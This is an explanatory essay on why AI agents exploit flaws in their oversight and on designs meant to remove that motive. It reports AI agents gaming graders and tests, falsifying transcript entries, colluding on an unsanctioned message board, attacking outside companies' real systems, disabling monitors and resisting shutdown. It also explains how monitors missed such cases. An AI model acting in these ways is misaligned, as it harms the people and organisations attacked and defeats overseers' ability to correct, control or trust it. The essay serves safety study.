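If "stronger models exploit more" means that they cheat in a larger share of runs, these figures are strong evidence against it. Some of the most capable models are at the top of the table. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but error could not plausibly explain the gap between 1% and 60%.

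The figures provide much less evidence about flaws that only a strong reasoner could find. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Any of the 20 models could presumably think of deleting a file, so the test mostly measures which models are willing to take that shortcut.

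### Separating ability from inclination

Let a be the probability that an agent finds a way to exploit its overseer, and w the probability that it uses a way it has found. The share of runs in which it cheats is then

a × w.

A cheating rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that finds a flaw in 80% of runs and uses 1% of those it finds, or from one that finds a flaw in 1% of runs and uses 80% of them. If a better version of each agent found flaws in 90% of runs and was just as willing to use them as before, the first would cheat in 0.9% of runs and the second in 72%.

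The first description almost certainly fits GPT-6.2 Astra better for the easy flaws in Gray Swan's scenarios. OpenAI seems to have made its models much less willing to use such flaws. For flaws that no current model can find, a is close to zero, so the value of w doesn't affect the results.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention it to 8.5% when they listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The models were equally capable in each case, so much of the cheating came from inclination. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

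Telling a model not to cheat did not reduce cheating in an experiment METR published in 2025, which Rogero reprints. The model cheated in 80% of attempts both under the original instructions and when METR asked it not to cheat. It cheated in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

Agents also appear more likely to cheat after seeing another agent's cheat succeed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

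That jump could partly reflect ability, since a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat. Vaid therefore also ran experiments that changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The agents saw the same example each time, so the differences reflect how inclined they were to cheat, or at least what they believed would be accepted.

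The effect also carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Sharing also lets a group exploit flaws that nearly all of its members would not find on their own. If each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw, on average one will find it. If the agents can read each other's work, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 will learn of it, because only one needs to find it.

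A model's inclination to cheat also seems to depend on how hard the task is to do honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training against cheating works only while the model is able to find an honest solution.

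This could explain part of Gray Swan's ranking, because a stronger model can finish more of a fixed set of tasks honestly and so has less reason to cheat on them. It would also mean that a low cheating rate on today's scenarios doesn't carry over to tasks at the limit of the same model's ability, which are the tasks developers most want to delegate.

Thaman also found that simple repairs to the test environments cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. So most of the flaws they used were easy to fix once somebody knew about them.

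Learning one kind of unwanted behaviour can also make a model more inclined to others. Anthropic's November 2025 study *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* examined this in a model that learned to exploit its graders. According to Rogero, the model became drastically more prone to other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training with human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

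If that result holds generally, a carelessly designed reward on a minor programming exercise could make an agent more willing to exploit a serious flaw elsewhere. The bookkeeping agent might learn from the program that ignores pence that fooling the accountant is acceptable, and do it again when it gets access to payments. The accountant would not notice the problem just by chatting with the agent.

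### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and return a secret string, or flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI had planned for the agents to work in isolation from one another.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to Gans and Holden, most of the tasks the agents went on to discuss had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents got no credit for stopping honestly. This was a design flaw, while the failed isolation was an implementation flaw.

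On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the unsanctioned message board. More than 50 other agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, the board's roughly 1,200 users had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 users had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents joined the attack even though they already had the answers. METR reports that within four hours, agents had found a cheat that produced the flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags, because the benchmark's published description had led them to expect a further check on how they had obtained them. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

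OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents falsely believed that it did, and their efforts to defeat the check turned a simple cheat into an attack on another company. The experiments on reward-seeking had shown that beliefs about a grader could change a model's choices in small programming tasks, and in this case such a belief affected how hundreds of agents acted for days.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to ability. METR thought the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

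The agents' inclination to take part in the attack is easier to see. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Their behaviour looks much like what Vaid later found in controlled experiments.

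These figures describe agents that had already found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used it, and nobody knows what the others would have done if they had found it. The incident also can't show whether stronger models were more likely to take part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't calculate what fraction of each model's copies took part without knowing how many of each OpenAI launched.

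Some of the agents also tried to subvert their own records. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some deliberately false entries. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious tests. In the cases it saw, the agents said they wanted to fool an automatic scorer they expected, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but it matters less for oversight because investigators depend on the same records as the scorer.

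An earlier episode bears on Christiano's hope that somebody would notice a flaw in time. Rogero, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, agents found a new way to communicate through the same system.

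OpenAI acted on the warning, but its fix closed only particular routes and left the agents as willing as before to look for others. Rogero argues that training had meanwhile reinforced the agents' cooperative search for exploits. That is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. All four took place in hacking exercises that an outside partner built. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

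In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 compromised outside computers and got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers assumed | The agents could not communicate with each other. | The agent could not reach the internet. |
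| Agents involved | About 1,200 communicating, about 700 attacking | Seven runs, each with one agent |
| What the agents were after | Mainly information about how the scorer worked | The flag in the assigned exercise |
| Concealment | False entries in about 7% of the transcripts studied | None found |

Anthropic found that Claude recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also found that Claude's reasoning was biased towards explaining away evidence that its surroundings were real.

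In an initial report in July, Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

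Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though this may have been chance, since it continued in most reruns.

The bias also affected oversight. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents, and some would have blocked the attacks. But one that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it also concluded, from that reasoning, that everything was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to evade oversight, so a monitor can evidently fail just by accepting an agent's mistaken account of its situation.

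To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30%. Nothing suggests that the newer models were less able to cause harm, so they were probably less inclined to. This is consistent with Gray Swan's finding that newer models from the same developer cheat less. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was correct in this case. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

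"No concealment" applies only to these four incidents, not to Claude models in general. The incidents do not include a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The institute also tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

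### Cases that nobody detects

Researchers can count only the cheating they detect. If an agent cheats with probability c and an investigator detects each case with probability d, the recorded rate is c × d. Suppose a weak agent cheats in 20% of runs and the investigator catches 90% of those cases, for a recorded rate of 18%. A stronger agent cheats in 30% of runs but hides it better, so the investigator catches only 40% of cases and the recorded rate is 12%. Someone who saw only the recorded rates would wrongly conclude that the stronger agent cheats less.

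This bias is probably small in Gray Swan's results, because its researchers wrote the scenarios and know what to look for. It could be large where investigators search ordinary logs. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of models' passes without a warning, compared with 3.4% of successful transcripts in another group's earlier audit of Cybench. The difference may be partly due to the choice of models and the test conditions, but a rate that varies this much between audits is not a good basis for comparing generations of models.

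Even a large search can miss serious cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked in that search. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But the first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find an agent that had misled its overseers without going online.

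An agent's written reasoning also doesn't always explain why it acted. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, so an overseer would have had to judge the other 28% by the actions alone. A stated rationale can also be misleading, as it was with Claude Mythos 5.

The most worrying cases of subversion, such as an agent preparing a treacherous turn or controlling the logs, are the least likely to be recorded. The recorded cases come mostly from agents that acted as soon as they saw a chance and left evidence behind. Nobody has caught an agent waiting for a better chance, which is some evidence that current models don't do this, but only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught one that did.

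Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting a flaw themselves, as Pan and colleagues did. They then know exactly what exploiting it looks like and can test agents of every size on it. But these experiments, like other tests, leave out flaws that nobody has thought of.

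## Designing an agent that has no reason to exploit a flaw

Engineers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has thought of. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the agent instead of the oversight system, so that it would have no reason to exploit any flaw it found.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky proposed a way to check whether a design meets this standard. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, designers imagine that the agent suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they expect it to do harm in that case, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the agent is to gain such power. The agent doesn't have to do anything useful with unlimited power to pass, and could simply notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself.

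The bookkeeping agent with three options fails the test, because it is harmless only while it can't find the option of taking over the ratings program. Yudkowsky compared such a design to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century, because they would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly.

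The test also rules out some plausible safety measures. In one, programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button when they see one, which works only if no gain is faster than their reactions. To pass the test, the agent would have to pause by itself whenever it gained an ability that nobody had approved. A list of forbidden actions has a similar weakness, since a stronger agent may think of something that isn't on it. An agent restricted to approved kinds of plan would not use new options until its users approved them.

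Christiano objected in the comments that it was ambitious to ask a system with many parts to stay safe if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He doubted the problem mattered much, because he didn't expect the AIs that design new AIs to overlook a massive gap in power. Yudkowsky replied that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself. Engineers would also have to build this detector correctly.

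### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives a related rule, that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with people. Designers should ask how to build an agent that wants an off switch to exist before they ask how to guard the switch. If an agent searches for a way onto the internet and finds none, its developers have thought of and blocked every route it considered. They can't be sure of doing so again, so they should build an agent that doesn't search at all for such a route.

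Ordinary safeguards then become a second line of defence. Engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, even though they don't expect it to. Developers should likewise keep an unfinished agent off the internet, even if they think it wouldn't do anything there. If it tries to connect, they should treat this as unexpected and find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Monitors and random audits with penalties also belong to this second line. Everitt and Hutter took a similar view of isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences.

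It is hard to make an agent want an off switch because being off gets in the way of almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The obvious fixes still leave the agent a reason to undermine the switch. If designers reward it for having a switch, it wants the switch to exist but doesn't want anyone to press it. If it wants people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it has a reason to change their wishes. If it wants to shut down once somebody presses the switch, it may first build a second agent to pursue its goal. Arbital calls this a major open problem.

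Vincent Conitzer has proposed giving an agent the primary goal of being switched off, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents. Such an agent wouldn't resist shutdown, but it might have a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

Good intentions may not remove the conflict either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to kill anyone, but it may still benefit from preventing people from overriding it. It could make itself indispensable or influence the few people with the power to override it. If 10 people out of 10 million have that power, ruining all 10 lives would reduce total welfare by only about one part in a million. Under Clark's assumptions, the agent would benefit from capturing the overseers if the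 gain toward its goal exceeded that loss.

Thorstad (2026) thinks in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such general arguments need stronger premises. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on might serve some of these goals and harm others. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working unless somebody tells it to stop.

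Thorstad also found the experimental evidence weaker than it first appears. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Newer models have replaced all of these models, and none in the experiment could do serious harm by staying on.

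### Why indifference may not be enough

Designers could aim for an agent that is indifferent to a safety measure. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* generally prefers this to enthusiasm for the measure, which has its own dangers. An agent that loved its off switch might replace it with a version it considered better. One that badly wanted to stay inside its confined environment might build a superintelligence outside to keep it there.

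An agent's indifference may be enough to preserve a switch on the wall, which stays there if nobody touches it. But if a measure exists only in the agent's own code, somebody has to copy it into each new version. Suppose the bookkeeping agent contains a routine that stops it after three failed reconciliations, and the company asks it to write its successor. The agent has nothing against the routine, but it writes only the code that serves its aims, so it leaves the routine out. To keep such a measure, the agent needs at least a small positive reason to do so.

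### Judging the future by today's reward rule

Everitt and Hutter examined two ways to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward rule. The simpler one, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes how the agent compares plans. With S again for the state of the world and Θ for the reward rule, let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward at step t. At step k, an ordinary agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

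R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

The redesigned agent uses today's rule, Θₖ, throughout:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

A more generous rule tomorrow would not increase this sum, but tomorrow's rule will determine how the agent behaves then, and today's agent may care about that.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's rule mistakenly gives 1 point for every entry, and the accountant is about to correct it to 1 point for every reconciled account. Under the mistaken rule, the agent makes 10 entries a day. Under the correct one, it would reconcile two accounts a day with one entry each. The agent could also rewrite the rule to give 1,000 points per entry. The table shows the daily score that each of three versions of the agent would predict.

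| What happens to the rule | Ordinary agent | Agent that uses today's rule and foresees its own change | Agent that uses today's rule and ignores its own change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The agent rewrites it | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| The accountant corrects it | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The ordinary agent rewrites the rule. The agent that foresees how it would change has no reason to do so, but it avoids the accountant because after a correction it would make only two entries a day, which today's rule gives a score of 2. In the game with rocks and diamonds, this kind of agent walks around the user and collects rocks.

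The agent in the last column plans as though it will follow its current rule forever, so it has no preference between being corrected and being left alone. When the accountant changes the rule, the agent follows the new one. In the game, it ends up collecting diamonds.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward rule doesn't directly affect anything else in the world. If suppliers gave discounts to companies whose agents had cooperative-looking rules, the agent might change its rule to get the discount. The second is that the rule scores the state of the world and not the rule itself. If the agent foresees its own change, the result also requires that the rule contain no information about what will happen. Otherwise the agent might alter the rule to see how the user reacts.

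Ignoring future changes has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to protect its rule from accidents, such as a disk fault. It may also spend the morning on entries that it deletes in the afternoon, after a correction it could have predicted. The method removes a reason for reward tampering but does not reduce reward gaming, because it does not improve the rule. The agent keeps making ten pointless entries a day until the accountant intervenes.

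*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea into a practical training method for agents that learn to estimate the value of their actions. The method also covers some cases without direct tampering with rewards or sensors.

### Tying the reward to something the agent can't change

Everitt and Hutter's other remedy, *direct learning*, makes the reward depend on a fact the agent can't influence. The agent's goal is whatever the user really wants, and it treats her ratings only as evidence of that. If the bookkeeping agent overwrites a 0 with a 1, it doesn't count the 1 as evidence of what the accountant wants, because it made the change itself. It therefore gains nothing by changing the rating.

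The agent gains from better evidence, so it may ask the user useful questions, but it may also interrogate her by force. It needs to know how her ratings relate to her wishes, and it can't learn this from data because it never observes her wishes directly, so the designers have to specify the relationship. If they tell the agent that she always rates sincerely, it may trust a rating she gave under threat, but if they make her seem less reliable than she is, it may dismiss a genuine correction.

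The agent could instead follow the rule that the user would have chosen if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way, such as going to the accountant and waiting. Everitt and Hutter call this a *counterfactual* reward function. Threatening her achieves nothing, because it can't change what she would have said without the threat. The agent can learn from experience to predict her choice, if whatever determines her choice works the same way in the imagined case.

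However, the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made if it had only waited. Suppose it discovers a new accounting trick, which she then forbids. She would never have heard of the trick if the agent had waited, so the imagined rule doesn't cover it. Both versions can also take a lot of computing power. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining the remedies, so that the agent learns what the user wants but ignores the possibility that its learning process will be changed. Users could then replace that process if it caused trouble.

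Recent experiments with language models test simpler ways of keeping the reward out of the agent's reach. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models did a task and then graded their own work. When the grade determined their reward, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. The problem was worst on ambiguous tasks such as summarization, and milder when the models still graded themselves but their grades didn't affect the reward.

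*MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards each action based on how useful an overseer expects it to be, rather than on its later results. The agent then has no reason to set up a trick that would increase its reward several steps later, unless the overseer's approval rewards the set-up. In one example, an agent that handles loan applications hides an applicant's nationality in a summary. If the overseer relies on a prediction market, traders may spot the hidden information and predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without understanding why it will score well.

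### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off. In their model, a robot that wants whatever is best for the person can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to stop it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her, and only she knows which.

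| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 5 more than either alternative, because she allows the action only when it is good. In general, if U is the value of the action to a human who always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is

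Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

Here both terms are 10 × 0.5 = 5. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9. Human mistakes can remove the gain altogether. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that she decides wrongly. Waiting then beats acting at once by

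10 × (1 − p − e).

So the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot is 90% confident and the human is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 7, so the robot acts without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes reasonable, since a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let him switch it off. But it means a robot loses its reason to wait as it gets better at predicting what people want. Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful.

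*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns the human's preferences from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not. Researchers have also begun to train agents on the larger family of problems that includes this game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes one such agent, AssistanceZero, which helped people effectively in the game Minecraft while having to consider more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

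The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and her AI assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

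| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, she should approve only when she has the new system. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses her half the time, even though the assistant has exactly the same goals as she does and she reasons without error.

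If the assistant could tell her which code it had, always asking would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, so a full exchange of information solves the problem. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less often.

### What happens when the agent's program contains an error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that these results also depend on the robot being programmed correctly. Suppose a programmer enters a 100% chance that the action is worth +10, when it should be 50%. Acting at once is really worth 0 and waiting is worth 5, but the robot expects 10 from either, so it sees no gain in waiting. If it thinks the human makes even occasional mistakes, it prefers to act, and if she reaches for the switch, it takes this as one of her mistakes.

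Carey's example concerns an error in the reward model. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, someone has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whichever value is correct, and nothing the human tells it can change that. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the human does.

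An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot learns from a shutdown order only which of the two values is correct, and it favors both, so the order gives it no reason to stop. Carey tried several other designs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
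| Separate code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Separate code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the situation in which the switch works | Avoids that situation | Negative |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the error | 0 |

The 0.9 comes from telling the robot to take the safe action and then, if it takes the risky path, telling it to shut down. The robot earns 1 in the 90% of cases where it is correct and 0 where it is faulty. Carey also considered giving the robot whatever reward it would have earned by staying on. That works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, for example because the robot could use the switch's parts for something else.

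Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever overrule a shutdown order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues considered this behavior desirable, while Carey considered it a flaw. Overruling the order helps when the human is wrong and the agent's model is right, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the agent's model is wrong.

### Who checks the safeguard

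As Carey's result illustrates, a remedy for implementation flaws must itself be implemented, and engineers can make mistakes when they build it. For example, a program meant to evaluate plans by the current reward rule might accidentally use a future version of the rule. If engineers add a monitor to catch that bug, the monitor may have bugs too.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a similar regress for a superintelligent agent that accepts constraints it could overcome. The agent might value the constraints, but designers would still need to know how to give it the right values. Its architecture might make the constraints impossible to overcome, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture for a superintelligent agent. Or the agent might be too weak to overcome them, which contradicts the assumption that it could.

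The regress could end with a safeguard that is simpler than the system it protects. Carey suggested a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. Errors in the reward model or the prior would then matter much less. But even when the agent's reward model is wrong, the rest of the agent must have no reason to remove the module and should have a slight reason to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not describe one in full.

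*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for changing nearly any goal so that the agent accepts corrections. The method first gives the agent an effortless way to refuse any correction, which makes it pointless to block corrections in other ways. It then scores each action by what the action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not the agent actually refuses them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting corrections.

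Suppose the bookkeeping agent's work is worth 10 if nobody corrects it and 5 on average if it accepts corrections. It could also spend some time disabling the correction channel, which would leave its work worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works and refuses corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the channel, then works | 9 | 9.1 |
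| Works and accepts corrections | 5 | 10.1 |

If the designers had only forbidden the original agent from refusing corrections, it would have disabled the correction channel, because doing so scored 9 rather than 5. Under the transformed goal, the agent does the same work but accepts corrections. It also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that changes the reward rule comes too late to increase that reward.

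Hudson tested the idea by describing the transformed goal in the instructions given to three language models. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. The method gave them no reason to avoid exploiting the tests, and with the transformed goal they still tried to do so in about 92% of attempts.

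The method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking corrections when doing so has no downside for the agent, so developers have to make disrupting the correction channel at least slightly disadvantageous. Hudson also extended the method to agents that create other agents, which addresses the problem of a successor lacking the safeguard. That version assumes the designers already know which actions would create an agent that resists correction.

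### Separate objectives and proofs

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five objectives. They are, in order of priority, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify breaking a safety objective. Nayebi also bounds the damage from errors. In the one-step case, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

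C × ε,

where ε combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. If C is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%. If ε is 4, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing.

This partly answers Carey, because small errors now create only a small risk. But the proof needs a limit on the error for every possible history, including untested ones, and a sign error like Carey's could easily exceed that limit. An agent that waits for approval before each action also needs people who can judge every request. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally reduce performance a lot, though Hudson proved that his method doesn't reduce it at all as long as nobody requests a correction.

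Nayebi shows that no program can determine for every agent whether it is safe. For any computer program, one could design an agent that does something terrible if and only if that program eventually finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved is impossible. Engineers can still prove things about a small module that they wrote to be easy to check, although a proof about code doesn't cover the machine that runs it. Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, but such a check can't rule out an agent that waits until later to do harm.

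### Several safeguards at once

If no safeguard is perfect, developers can use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently and disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk of disaster is one in ten billion.

AI reviewers' shared blind spots undermine this independence, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the same happens when one kind of AI builds, defends and tests a system. Even a 0.1% chance of a mistake that defeats all ten techniques would be ten million times the calculated risk.

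*The Law of Stop* recommends protections that don't need the agent's cooperation, such as permissions that limit what it can do before anyone has to stop it. Such protections are less likely to share a defect with the agent's own goals. Arbital's approach also combines different kinds of protection. Designers first assume that every outside barrier will fail and try to build an agent that would be safe anyway. They then build the barriers, assuming they got the agent wrong.

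A failure in the agent's design can make the barriers more likely to fail, because an agent that wants to escape will look for weaknesses in them. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of producing such an agent, and a barrier fails 1% of the time in ordinary use. If the agent gets through the barrier half the time, the risk of escape is one in 200. Multiplying the two 1% figures would understate that risk as one in 10,000, because the barrier's failure rate in ordinary use doesn't account for an agent trying to get through.
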